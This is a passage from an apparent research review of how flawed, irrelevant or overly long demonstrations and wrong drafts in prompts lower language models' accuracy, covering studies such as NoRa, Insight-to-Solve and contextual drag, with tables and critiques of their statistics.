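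The oddness of the edited demonstrations doesn't fully explain why they were harmful. As a control, the researchers replaced the reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east," for which neither a positive nor a negative label is right. Llama-2-7B still scored 85.6% after 32 of these, compared with 56.9% after 32 edited reviews with correct labels.

Qiu and colleagues explain this as a change in the evidence the prompt provides. A model infers from the demonstrations what the task is, what the inputs look like, and which features matter. Correct examples can support wrong conclusions about these. For example, if a prompt labels many sentences of the form "I can't say this film is wonderful" as negative, the labels fit both "judge the review" and "give the opposite of what the adjective suggests".

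They also work out when an edited demonstration has negative utility. Let w be the weight that the model gives to this demonstration and m the total weight of all the edited ones, with the weights of the whole prompt adding up to 1. Removing the demonstration changes m to (m − w) ÷ (1 − w). For small changes, this gives:

utility ≈ −[w × (1 − m) ÷ (1 − w)] × (rate at which errors increase with m)

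With 32 equally weighted demonstrations, half of them edited, removing an edited one lowers m from 50% to about 48.4%. The part in square brackets is never negative, so the demonstration hurts if errors increase with m and helps if they decrease. This explains how the same demonstration can be harmful for ordinary reviews and useful for edited ones. Predicting which edits will do harm still requires measuring how errors change with m.

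Some demonstrations can affect a model's answers more than others, depending on their position. When Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of the 32 demonstrations, Llama-2-7B scored 72.9% with the edited ones in random positions but 58.1% with them last, next to the test question. Llama-3.1-8B did worst when the edited ones came first.

The researchers added irrelevant numbers to demonstrations of math word problems, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are, but left the solutions unchanged. On the harder problems, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2% when all 16 demonstrations contained these distractions, while the 13B version was unaffected.

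### Long solutions and reasoning models

DeepSeek evaluates its reasoning model R1 without demonstrations, out of concern that they lower its scores. One possible reason is that the usual demonstrations are short solutions written when models were weaker. In *From Harm to Help*, Haonan Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried better demonstrations. For each test problem, they searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the most similar questions and put those in the prompt with R1's full reasoning. They tested five models from the Qwen3 and R1-Distill families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The R1-Distill models were trained on R1's reasoning, so the demonstrations matched the style of their training data.

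Every model did worse with demonstrations than without them. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, scores fell by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points with one demonstration and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they fell by 1 to 5 points with one demonstration and 4 to 8 with three. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 6 points is about two problems, but a 35-point drop is hard to attribute to chance.

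The researchers propose two causes. The first is that a model may mistake a similar-looking problem for the same problem and copy its steps. In one example, the test problem asks for arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. The demonstration uses the same digits to form two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and splits them into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model copied this step and wrote that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18.

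That conclusion is true. The digits add up to 36, and for divisibility by 11 the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11. An odd difference is impossible with a total of 36, and a difference of 22 would need four different digits that add up to 7, so both sums must be 18. The model's reasoning is still poor, because it copied the claim without deriving it and didn't account for the last digit having to be even. But this is a weak example of a demonstration that leads a model to a false step.

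The other proposed cause is that models fail to extract a useful strategy and adapt it. One demonstration turns a seating rule into a list of forbidden neighbouring pairs. The test problem forbids anyone from sitting between two occupied chairs, so a solver could use the same strategy to list forbidden groups of three. Instead, the model assumed that no two neighbouring chairs could be occupied. This may also be copying, since the demonstration's rule forbade pairs. In a physics problem, the model failed to correct for time dilation when calculating how far a decaying particle travels, although the demonstration had shown that step.

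These are selected cases, so they don't show how often each failure occurs. The demonstrations were also long, with those for AIME averaging about 6,100 tokens of reasoning and the longest reaching almost 14,000. Length alone might do harm, and reasoning that long may well include abandoned attempts and mistakes that R1 later corrected, even if the final answer is right.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, provide some of the missing counts. They gave Ministral-3-8B, a small open-weight model, successful solutions to other problems before it attempted MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems:

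| Demonstrations | Average prompt length | Accuracy | Responses that gave a demonstration's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% | – |
| 3 random | 3,859 tokens | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| 1 similar | 3,807 tokens | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| 3 similar | 11,112 tokens | 26.5% | 64.3% |

With three similar demonstrations in the prompt, the model usually answered one of the demonstration questions instead of the new one. About 87% of its wrong answers were answers to a demonstration. If the demonstrations had been flawed, this would look like strong evidence that the model was copying errors, but the answers it copied were correct for the demonstrations they came from.

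Similar and random demonstrations did equally badly at equal prompt lengths, which suggests that length matters more than resemblance, although the number of demonstrations also differed. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used ideal demonstrations, which were paraphrased problems solved by the same method as the test problem but with a different answer. A short prompt containing these beat both no demonstrations and irrelevant ones. As they repeated the same ideal demonstration, accuracy rose at first but eventually fell below both baselines. Length alone can therefore make a prompt harmful, since every added token was correct and relevant.

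Demonstrations may also affect how long the model reasons. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model without instruction tuning, found that longer demonstrations generally raised scores on MATH-500. The model's developers omitted demonstrations on harder problems because these can limit how long a model reasons.

Correct solutions don't always hurt strong models, however. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) also retrieved another model's reasoning on similar problems, but found improvements on the 2025 and 2026 AIME problems. GPT-5 rose from 86.7% to 91.7%, GPT-OSS-120B from 78.3% to 85.0%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash from 53.3% to 80.0%. GPT-5's gain is only three problems out of 60. Gemini's is much larger, but part of it may have come from completing more attempts. On one problem the paper describes, all eight of Gemini's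 attempts without retrieval broke off before reaching an answer.

These models are more capable than the ones Haonan Wang and colleagues used, which may help them distinguish the demonstration from the problem. The studies also use different sets of solved problems, so capability may not fully explain the difference.

Capable models still need examples when they could not have learned from training what the task is. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to navigate a made-up network of words that only the prompt described, and answer without reasoning. GPT-6.1-Terra improved substantially with demonstrations and got more than 80% right with 32 of them. A competition problem, by contrast, contains everything the model needs to know about the task, so a demonstration adds less.

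### Keeping the lesson and removing the demonstration

If models copy from demonstrations, one remedy is to remove the demonstration before the model answers. Haonan Wang and colleagues first tried a simple version, in which the model wrote its reasoning with the demonstration in the prompt, then answered from a new prompt containing only the question and that reasoning. This did better than an ordinary prompt with one demonstration but worse than a prompt with none, presumably because the reasoning had already picked up mistakes.

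Their full method, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), removes the demonstration earlier:

1. The model compares the two questions without solving the new one, and notes where they differ.
2. It reads the demonstration's solution alongside this comparison, and writes down which techniques should carry over.
3. It solves the new problem with these notes but without the demonstration's solution.

In the seating problem, the comparison could show that the old rule concerns pairs and the new one concerns groups of three. The notes could then include advice to list the forbidden groups. The separation isn't complete, since one of the published prompts for the last step still includes the demonstration's question. An extended version, I2S+, has the model suggest changes to its reasoning, review them and adopt the best one, for up to three rounds.

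I2S beat direct answering on AIME 2025 for all three open-weight models in the main test, and it raised GPT-4.1 from 34% to 48%. But it also uses more computation, because the model processes the new question three times. A fairer comparison is a majority vote, in which the model solves the problem several times without demonstrations and the most common answer wins:

| Model | Direct answer | Vote of 3 | I2S | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
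|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 44.7% | 42.7% |

I2S beats a vote of three by less than one problem on AIME and by no more than 0.2 points on GPQA. A vote of 32, which takes roughly as much computation as I2S+, beats I2S+ on AIME for every model. The I2S+ scores also come from each model's best round of revision, which inflates them. I2S clearly avoids the harm of an ordinary demonstration, but these results are weak evidence that the model learns much from the demonstration.

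Zhang and colleagues found something similar with a different method of extracting lessons. Ministral-3-8B scored between 87.4% and 88.5% on MATH-500 when the prompt contained short written lessons instead of full solutions. This avoided the fall to 68.1% or 26.5%, but was hardly better than the 87.5% it scored with neither lessons nor solutions. Lessons can also leave out useful information. On MiddleMatch, a retrieval task, Qwen3-8B scored 31.3% without demonstrations, 46.1% with full ones and at most 39.1% with lessons.

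### Two baselines

Since correct demonstrations can help or harm, a study of flawed ones needs two baselines, one with no demonstrations and one with correct versions of the same demonstrations. Together they split the total effect into two parts:

flawed − none = (correct − none) + (flawed − correct)

Each word stands for the model's accuracy with that prompt. The first bracket is the effect of having a demonstration, and the second is the effect of the flaw. Qiu and colleagues report both baselines for a set of hard logic problems. Their altered demonstrations are correct but contain distracting facts in a shuffled order, and the same calculation applies:

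| Model | None | Clean | Altered | Clean − none | Altered − clean | Altered − none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% | +18.0 | −6.9 | +11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% | +4.8 | −5.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% | −1.4 | −1.3 | −2.7 |

Altering the demonstrations lowered accuracy by about the same amount for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen still did much better with the altered demonstrations than with none, while Llama lost the whole benefit of having them. Llama ended 1.1 points below its no-demonstration score, which is within the variation between runs. About half of Gemma's loss came from having demonstrations at all. A researcher needs the no-demonstration baseline to see that Gemma did better without demonstrations, and the clean baseline to avoid blaming the alteration for the whole loss. Using both baselines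 matters most for reasoning models, because even correct demonstrations can greatly reduce their accuracy.

The correct demonstration should also match the flawed one in length, position and similarity to the test question, since each of these can change accuracy on its own. The simplest way to do this is to copy the correct demonstration and change only the step under study.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, three random demonstrations raised Gemma-4-E4B's score on MATH-500 from 67.7% to 77.9%. But when another model extracted the final answers from responses marked wrong, the score without demonstrations rose to about 91%. Many of those answers had been right but in the wrong format. The demonstrations may therefore have taught the model little more than how to present its answer, which a flawed demonstration could do just as well.

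## Which kinds of wrong step do the damage

Flawed rationales did far more harm in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues than in the studies of invalid rationales. Their benchmark, NoRa ("noisy rationales"), inserts irrelevant or inaccurate steps into otherwise correct demonstrations. GPT-3.5 solved 6.0% of base-9 additions after the worst of these demonstrations, compared with 46.4% after clean demonstrations and 7.2% after none. These scores are dated, since they come from a model released in 2023. But the benchmark varies the kind and number of bad steps separately, so it can help explain why some flawed rationales sharply reduce a model's accuracy while others barely affect it.

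### A base-9 addition with extra steps

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry happens at nine. In the clean solution of 86 + 57, the first step is 6 + 7 = 13 in base 10. Dividing 13 by 9 gives 1, which is carried, and a remainder of 4, which is written down. The next step is 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, which gives another carry of 1 and a remainder of 5, so the answer is 154.

The version with inaccurate steps adds "13 + 8 = 21" after the first sum and "5 + 9 = 14" near the end. The version with irrelevant steps adds remarks such as the fact that thirteen is the atomic number of aluminium. Both versions keep all the original steps, none of which uses the added material.

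A noise ratio, ε, sets how many steps the researchers insert into a rationale with k steps:

inserted steps = ε × k, rounded to the nearest whole number

The clean base-9 solutions have eight steps. Ratios of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 therefore add two, four and six steps, which are the benchmark's easy, medium and hard levels. A prompt normally has three demonstrations, so at the hard level 18 of its 42 steps are added ones.

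The inaccurate steps in the arithmetic tasks are unusual errors. The statement 13 + 8 = 21 is false in base 9, where the sum is 22, but true in base 10. The clean solution also uses base 10 for its column sums, but it labels them as base 10 and then converts the result. In the base-11 example that the paper prints, the two "inaccurate" steps, 10 + 5 = 15 and 0 + 11 = 11, are true in both base 10 and base 11. Some of the harm may therefore come from irrelevant sums, whether or not they are false.

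### Some tasks suffer more than others

The benchmark also has two tasks with commands and one with family relations. In the command tasks, the model translates an instruction such as "walk right twice" into a sequence of actions (turn right, walk, turn right, walk), following conventions that it has to learn from the demonstrations. One version tests commands of the same length as those in the demonstrations, and the other tests longer ones. In the family task, the model works out, for example, that a husband's son's son is a grandson. These are GPT-3.5's results, averaged over the three noise levels:

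| Task | No demonstrations | Clean | Irrelevant steps | Inaccurate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2% | 46.4% | 32.1% | 13.1% |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5% | 23.9% | 14.5% | 8.1% |
| Commands, equal length | 8.8% | 32.7% | 25.4% | 26.0% |
| Commands, longer | 0.0% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Family relations | 40.0% | 45.7% | 42.7% | 32.8% |

In base 9, inaccurate steps lowered the model's score by 33 points and irrelevant ones by 14, but the model still did better than with no demonstrations. The family task was the only one where the model did worse, on average, with inaccurate steps than with no demonstrations.

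Inaccurate and irrelevant steps did about equal harm in the command tasks, probably because the inaccurate steps there are nearly irrelevant too. The researchers wrote false statements about instructions that the solution doesn't use, to avoid contradicting the rest of it. For example, one solution about walking and looking includes the claim that "jump" means run. A model can disregard that as easily as an irrelevant remark about traffic rules, unless the test question mentions jumping.

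Irrelevant steps did less damage when they stayed close to the task. At the hard level in base 9, GPT-3.5 scored 26.6% with examples containing unrelated science facts, 30.6% with unhelpful remarks about base 9, and 33.0% with general comments on the procedure.

Three other models from the same period showed similar weaknesses. At the medium level in base 9, Google's Gemini-Pro fell from 88.0% with clean demonstrations to 72.3% with irrelevant steps and 21.2% with inaccurate ones. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, fell from 27.5% to 16.3% and 3.7%. Llama 2 70B lost only about 2 points, but it started at just 4.9%. Gemini-Pro, which scored 12.7% without demonstrations, gained the most from clean ones and lost the most from flawed ones.

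### How many bad steps it takes

In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues inserted between one and six steps into each demonstration:

| Inserted steps | Base 9, irrelevant | Base 9, inaccurate | Commands, irrelevant | Commands, inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| 1 | 46.4% | 34.8% | 32.8% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 24.8% | 34.2% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 15.1% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
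| 4 | 30.5% | 11.1% | 30.6% | 31.4% |
| 5 | 28.8% | 6.8% | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| 6 | 25.3% | 6.2% | 29.2% | 27.3% |

In base 9, one irrelevant remark per demonstration did no harm, but one stray sum lowered the score by almost 12 points. With commands, the first inserted step of either kind caused much of the loss, and the next five together lowered scores by another 4 to 7 points. The command scores start higher than before because this test used only examples of similar length.

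Adding more flawed demonstrations can help or hurt. With two inaccurate steps in each, GPT-3.5's base-9 accuracy rose from 17.5% with one demonstration to 25.6% with five. With six inaccurate steps in each, it fell from 11.3% to 5.7%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the effect of the first demonstration predicts the direction, so if one flawed demonstration is better than none, more should help further. The six-step case contradicts this, because one demonstration beat none (11.3% against 7.2%) but more reduced accuracy. Perhaps the model learns what a base-9 solution looks like from the first demonstration, and each further one only makes it more likely to add stray sums.

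The paper also extends Xie and colleagues' proof that a model can infer the task from its examples. It adds an error term proportional to the noise ratio, which loosens the guarantee on the model's accuracy. But the researchers assume this proportionality instead of deriving it, and they use the same term for irrelevant and inaccurate steps. The theory therefore can't explain why inaccurate steps did so much more harm in arithmetic.

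The accuracy figures also don't show what the model was doing wrong. Two answers in the paper, both given after demonstrations with inaccurate steps, suggest more than one problem. For 67 + 25 in base 9, the model correctly found the last two digits, 0 and 3, but then added an unnecessary sum, 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and answered 203 instead of 103. The extra sum resembles the stray sums in its prompt. For 57 + 26, also in base 9, it correctly found 4 for the units and 8 for the next column but answered 48, reversing the digits, which none of the demonstrations had done.

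NoRa scatters its steps through the rationale and doesn't compare positions, so it doesn't show whether an early error is worse than a late one. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) examines the effect of position in a model's own chain of thought. For a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the first step was wrong. The gap was 43% on hard questions and 33% on easier ones, so difficulty doesn't explain all of it. A wrong first step in a demonstration may matter less, because the model doesn't have to build on it to answer the question it is given.

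### Why checking and voting helped little

The researchers tested two methods in which GPT-3.5 corrects mistakes itself. In the first, it reviews its answer for problems and tries again. This lowered its base-9 accuracy from 46.4% to 24.3% when the demonstrations were clean, and barely changed it when they had inaccurate steps (from 13.1% to 14.8%). In the second, it rewrites the demonstrations before using them, which raised accuracy with inaccurate steps to only 17.6%. GPT-3.5 solves just 7% of base-9 sums unaided, so it cannot reliably identify the wrong steps in a base-9 solution.

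Majority voting over five attempts did little to make up for inaccurate demonstrations. It raised base-9 accuracy from 46.4% to 61.5% when the demonstrations were clean, but only from 6.0% to 7.5% when each one contained six inaccurate steps.

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, helps to explain the difference. The main experiments used a temperature of 1, which allows a lot of randomness. At a temperature of 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and accuracy with clean demonstrations was 61.0%, almost the same as with the vote. Both methods remove random slips. With six inaccurate steps, lowering the temperature to 0 did not improve accuracy. All five attempts in a vote follow the same misleading prompt, so voting can help only if the right answer is still the most common one.

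*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found a similar pattern with misleading questions. Adding an irrelevant passage to the questions of a graduate economics exam lowered models' accuracy by about 11 points. Their answers stayed about as consistent across attempts, so choosing each model's most common answer would probably have kept many of the mistakes.

A third approach, self-denoising, hides random words in the demonstrations, has the model fill them in, and takes a vote over five such versions. In the family task, this raised accuracy with inaccurate steps from 32.8% to 56.3%, while voting without the reconstruction step reached 42.5%. The gain was more or less accidental, because the researchers found that the model had often dropped the whole rationale from the reconstructed demonstrations and kept only the answer. Having no rationale therefore worked better than having a flawed one in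 this task. Accuracy with the same method fell to about 10% for commands, where the model needed the explanation of the rules.

### Rewriting the steps with one clean example

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model needs outside help, and propose to give it a single clean demonstration. Their method, contrastive denoising (CD-CoT), has four steps:

1. The model reads the clean demonstration beside a flawed one. The prompt states that the second has a correct answer but a "distracted explanation", and asks for a corrected explanation modelled on the first. The model writes five versions.
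2. A simple check discards versions that no longer reach the demonstration's known answer, and two of the remaining ones are kept at random.
3. The rewritten demonstrations and the clean one go into two new prompts, and the model solves the test problem five times in total.
4. The most common answer wins.

In the aluminium example, the rewritten solution keeps every step of the calculation and drops the chemistry. Averaged over all tasks and noise levels, the method beat the ordinary flawed prompt by 17.8 points. But it also gives the model an extra correct demonstration and a vote, either of which would help without any rewriting. A further test in base 9 separates these effects:

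| Prompt | 2 inaccurate steps | 4 inaccurate steps | 6 inaccurate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three flawed demonstrations | 23.2% | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Same, plus one clean demonstration | 36.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |
| Same, plus one clean demonstration and a vote | 44.7% | 32.3% | 24.3% |
| Rewritten, plus one clean demonstration | 42.6% | 43.0% | 37.0% |
| Rewritten, plus one clean demonstration and a vote | 53.0% | 58.7% | 47.0% |

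Rewriting added about 8 points at the lowest noise level and 23 at the highest, compared with a prompt that also had the clean demonstration and a vote. It didn't fully repair the damage, since it still scored below the 67.3% reached with four clean demonstrations and a vote.

When a clean demonstration was available, deleting the flawed ones helped only if they were badly flawed. With one clean base-9 demonstration alone, the model scored 24.8%. Adding three flawed demonstrations raised the score to 36.5% when each had two inaccurate steps, but lowered it to 16.1% when each had six. Rewriting the badly flawed demonstrations worked better than deleting them.

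The method used about 5,600 to 5,800 tokens per base-9 question, compared with roughly 800 to 1,000 for an ordinary prompt and 2,200 to 2,800 for a vote. Much of the method's token use comes from rewriting new demonstrations for every question, so someone who reuses the same demonstrations could rewrite them once and save most of those tokens.

The method also needs a capable model. At the medium level of inaccurate steps in base 9, Gemini-Pro improved from 21.2% to 76.7%, but Mixtral improved only from 3.7% to 4.7%, and Llama 2 didn't improve at all. With irrelevant steps, Mixtral got worse. Zhou and colleagues also tried having GPT-3.5 write the clean demonstration. In base 9, it produced two correct solutions in 50 attempts, and the researchers needed the known answer to pick them out. With one of these solutions, the method scored 47.0% at the medium level of inaccurate steps, up from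 the original 10.1% but below the 58.7% it reached with a human-written example.

Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, propose a way to filter out bad rationales without a clean demonstration. They split a rationale after some step, have a model write an alternative continuation that contains a deliberate error, and then ask which continuation follows better from the first part. In one example, a sound calculation of a triangle's side gives √51, and the corrupted version confuses two sides and gives 10. They repeat this at several points and multiply two scores:

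reliability = (share of comparisons that the original wins) × (model's confidence that the rationale reaches the right answer)

Both continuations come from a language model and sound equally fluent, so the judge can't simply prefer its own style. Sun and colleagues report that the rationales they selected made better demonstrations on mathematics and commonsense questions. But the judge has to recognise the deliberate error, which may be difficult on a task like base-9 addition, where GPT-3.5 lacks the knowledge to tell a bad step from a good one.

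### Why invalid rationales did so little harm elsewhere

When Boshi Wang and colleagues replaced the sound reasoning in worked examples with invalid reasoning, text-davinci-002's accuracy on grade-school word problems fell by only 9 points. Flawed steps inserted into NoRa's examples lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on base-9 arithmetic by up to 40 points. The two studies used different models, tasks and errors, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

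Bad steps do less damage when a model already knows how to do the task. Zhou and colleagues also inserted noise into demonstrations for the same collection of word problems, GSM8K. Accuracy was 84.3% without demonstrations, 87.7% with clean ones and 84.3% with noisy ones, so the noise cancelled the demonstrations' whole benefit of only 3.4 points. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, the model scored 2.0% without demonstrations, 25.0% with clean ones and 13.0% with noisy ones.

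But prior knowledge can't be the full explanation, because GPT-3.5 solved 40% of the family problems unaided and fewer when the prompt contained inaccurate steps. The form of the errors may explain the drop. In the printed example, the solution correctly arrives at "grandson", then states that a grandson's mother is a grandfather, and still gives "grandson" as the answer. A model that imitates this pattern will add one more relation just before it answers, and might give that relation as its answer.

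Another difference is that NoRa adds steps, while Boshi Wang and colleagues replaced them. Their invalid solution to the problem about Leah has the usual number of steps, and each result appears to lead to the next. An inserted step interrupts the calculation and introduces a number or relation that the model shouldn't use. If the interruption alone did the harm, irrelevant and inaccurate steps should be equally harmful. They are in the task with commands, but in base 9, six irrelevant remarks per demonstration did less damage than three inaccurate sums.

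Fine-tuning experiments give some support to the idea that interruptions matter. According to *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), a model fine-tuned only on solutions with wrong final answers scored 63.1% on average, just 3.2% below one trained on correct solutions. Deleting, inserting or shuffling steps did far more harm than changing their content. Fine-tuning uses many examples, though, so the same may not hold for three demonstrations in a prompt. A direct test would compare adding a false step to a rationale with replacing a correct step with that same false one.

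The errors in base 9 are also the only ones here that follow a simple rule; the errors about Leah's chocolates have no rule in common. Nearly all the wrong sums in base 9 are ordinary base-10 addition, which the model has seen many times in training. On the Bayesian account, such a rule starts with a high probability, and each wrong sum raises it further.

NoRa's test with shuffled demonstrations fits this explanation. When the researchers gave each base-9 question another question's rationale but kept its own answer, GPT-3.5 scored 34.5%, compared with an average of 13.1% with inaccurate steps. The shuffled rationales were about the wrong numbers, but they still demonstrated base-9 addition correctly.

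*Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on errors that followed a rule and errors that did not. Each prompt had ten examples of a hidden rule, without rationales, and a warning that some might be wrong. The model had to write the rule as a short program, which the researchers ran on new cases. In arithmetic in bases 7, 8 and 9, the wrong examples were correct base-10 sums. In ciphers and list puzzles, the wrong examples had random letters or numbers in the answer.

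When one example in ten was wrong, DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step, lost between 6 and 14 points in arithmetic (11 on average) and between 4 and 8.5 points on the other tasks (6 on average). This is consistent with the idea that errors that follow a familiar rule are more harmful. But both the task and the kind of error differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. It would be stronger if the arithmetic examples had also included random wrong answers.

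The cipher and list results show that random errors also do more damage as their number grows. When GPT-4o wrote the program without reasoning first, its score on the list puzzles fell from 39.9% with no wrong examples to 26.1% when three in ten were wrong. However, its score on one cipher rose from 68.3% to 75.3% with one or two wrong examples.

Li and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require clean examples. The model suggests several rules from different subsets of the examples, a computer runs each rule on all ten, and the model revises the best rule using the cases it gets wrong. With one wrong example, DeepSeek-V3 then scored between 94% and 96% in all three bases. The correct examples outnumber the wrong one, and the computer can check which rule fits most of them. A stray step inside a rationale is harder to catch with this method because the demonstration's question and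 answer are both right.

### Reasoning models

Li and colleagues found that wrong examples can hurt even a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, though not on every task. When one example in ten was wrong, its score on the list puzzles fell from 76.0% to 68.4%, but its score on a cipher that reverses the alphabet stayed at 65%.

Although the score didn't change, R1 solved 15 of the 100 cipher problems only without the wrong example and another 15 only with it. The researchers take this as a sign that its reasoning is unstable under noise. But a model that samples its answers will also answer some problems differently when given the same prompt twice, so without two runs that leave out the wrong example, one can't tell how many of the 30 changes it caused. On the lists, R1 lost 25 problems and gained 6, which is better evidence of harm.

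More reasoning may make irrelevant material more damaging. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents, unrelated chat histories and misleading passages to the prompts of 11 datasets, and found that the performance of leading models dropped by up to 80%. With this material in the prompt, models did worse when they used more computation to reason, and their attention fell disproportionately on the distracting text. Prompt changes, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer all failed to solve the problem reliably. Training that also rewarded models for identifying the useful information in the prompt worked considerably better. The study didn't test demonstrations with false steps, but its results are a reason to doubt that longer reasoning will protect a model from them.

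## Failed attempts at the same problem

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models and found that showing them failed attempts at a problem usually lowered their accuracy on it. Software developers often put such attempts in prompts because they assume the model will improve on them.

### One or two wrong drafts

The tests covered eight tasks. Four were sets of competition problems, from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of AIME and of HMMT, a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. Two were multiple-choice question sets, GPQA Diamond and the broader MMLU-Redux. In CRUXEval, the model finds an input that makes a short program produce a given output. The last was the Game of 24, a number puzzle. GPT-5 and two Gemini models were tested only on the competition problems, because running them on all eight tasks would have cost too much.

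For each task, the researchers took drafts from the three open-weight models that scored highest on it, so the mistakes were ones that a good model makes. Each draft was a full written solution without the longer chain of thought behind it. The prompt instructed the model to go through the draft step by step, stop at the first fatal error, and mark the draft correct or incorrect. The model then had to write a complete solution, in which it could reuse sound ideas from the draft. Each model attempted each problem 16 times with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two:

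| Model | AIME 2025, no draft | One draft | Two drafts | Game of 24, no draft | One draft | Two drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% | – | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% | 77.3% | 56.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 78.3% | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 51.0% | 79.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.8% | 52.4% | 37.0% | 75.4% | 46.0% | 34.8% |
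| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 20.2% | 11.1% | 76.3% | 32.9% | 23.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, lost almost two thirds of its accuracy on AIME 2025 after reading one wrong draft. GPT-5 lost about 6 points. Size alone gave little protection, since Nvidia's Nemotron-32B lost slightly more on AIME than the 7B version. The paper's summary gives a typical drop of 10 to 20%, but on MMLU-Redux all eight open-weight models lost between 23 and 36 points with one draft.

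In a few cases, wrong drafts helped. On HMMT 2024, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 21.9% with no draft to 27.0% with two, and a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved from 5.1% to 9.8%. These models rarely solved the problems unaided, so they had little accuracy to lose, and they may have found useful steps in the wrong drafts of better models.

### Thirteen problems

Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that the three draft-writing models had together solved at least twice and failed at least twice. That left 13 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, 10 in AIME 2024, 16 in HMMT 2024 and 21 in HMMT 2025. The other four sets were larger, with 132 to 653 problems.

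The paper's 95% confidence intervals for the open-weight models are implausibly narrow. For GPT-OSS-20B with no draft on AIME 2025, the interval is 51.9% plus or minus 1.6 points. The usual formula gives about plus or minus 7 points for 208 attempts (16 at each of 13 problems). The interval could be narrower if the model nearly always solved some problems and nearly always failed the others, but its answers varied far more than that, since it solved 79% of the problems at least once when given five tries at each.

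Even with the wider margin, GPT-OSS-20B's 33-point loss is far too large to be chance, but the margin matters for GPT-5, for which the paper prints no intervals. GPT-5's scores amount to 182 correct attempts without a draft and 170 with one, a difference that chance could produce. It lost another 6 points on HMMT 2025 and less than 1 on AIME 2024, and gained 1 on HMMT 2024. Over all four competitions, its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 82.8%, a loss of about 3 points with a margin of error about as large. A wrong draft may well have hurt GPT-5 a little, but the evidence is weak.

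The results for the two Gemini models need checking. Their printed scores are identical to two decimal places in six of the twelve conditions, including all three for AIME 2025. Two different models would rarely agree so often, so someone may have copied figures from one row to the other.

### The instruction to check the draft

Much of GPT-OSS-20B's loss came from the instruction to check the draft first. In a variation on the main test, the researchers kept the draft but removed that instruction. The model's accuracy on AIME 2025 was then 46.6%, compared with 18.8% with the instruction and 51.9% with no draft. Removing the instruction also reduced the loss in the other three competitions, but accuracy in each remained about 10 points or more below its level with no draft.

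Checking helped some other models. Nemotron-32B scored 49.4% on GPQA with the instruction to check and 39.4% without it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that explicit checking partly reduces contextual drag. That is reasonable for Nemotron-32B on GPQA but wrong for GPT-OSS-20B in mathematics. The best-known number in the study therefore measures the combined effect of a wrong draft and the way the prompt asks about it.

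Rearranging the prompt had mixed effects too. Models tend to use the beginning and end of a prompt more than the middle, so the researchers put the problem first and moved the draft to the middle. This raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 48.5% to 53.6% on HMMT 2025 but lowered it from 81.0% to 55.5% on CRUXEval.

### How closely new answers resemble the draft

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to measure what a model takes from a draft. In this game, the player adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides four whole numbers from 1 to 13, using each exactly once, to make 24. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers at the tips and an operation wherever two branches join. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of items that must be inserted, deleted or relabeled to turn one tree into another.

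Suppose the numbers are 8, 4, 6 and 2, and the wrong draft is (8 − 4) × 6 + 2, which makes 26. A model that changes the plus to a minus gets (8 − 4) × 6 − 2, which makes 22 and is also wrong. That answer is one edit from the draft. A correct solution, 8 × 6 ÷ (4 − 2), is five edits away:

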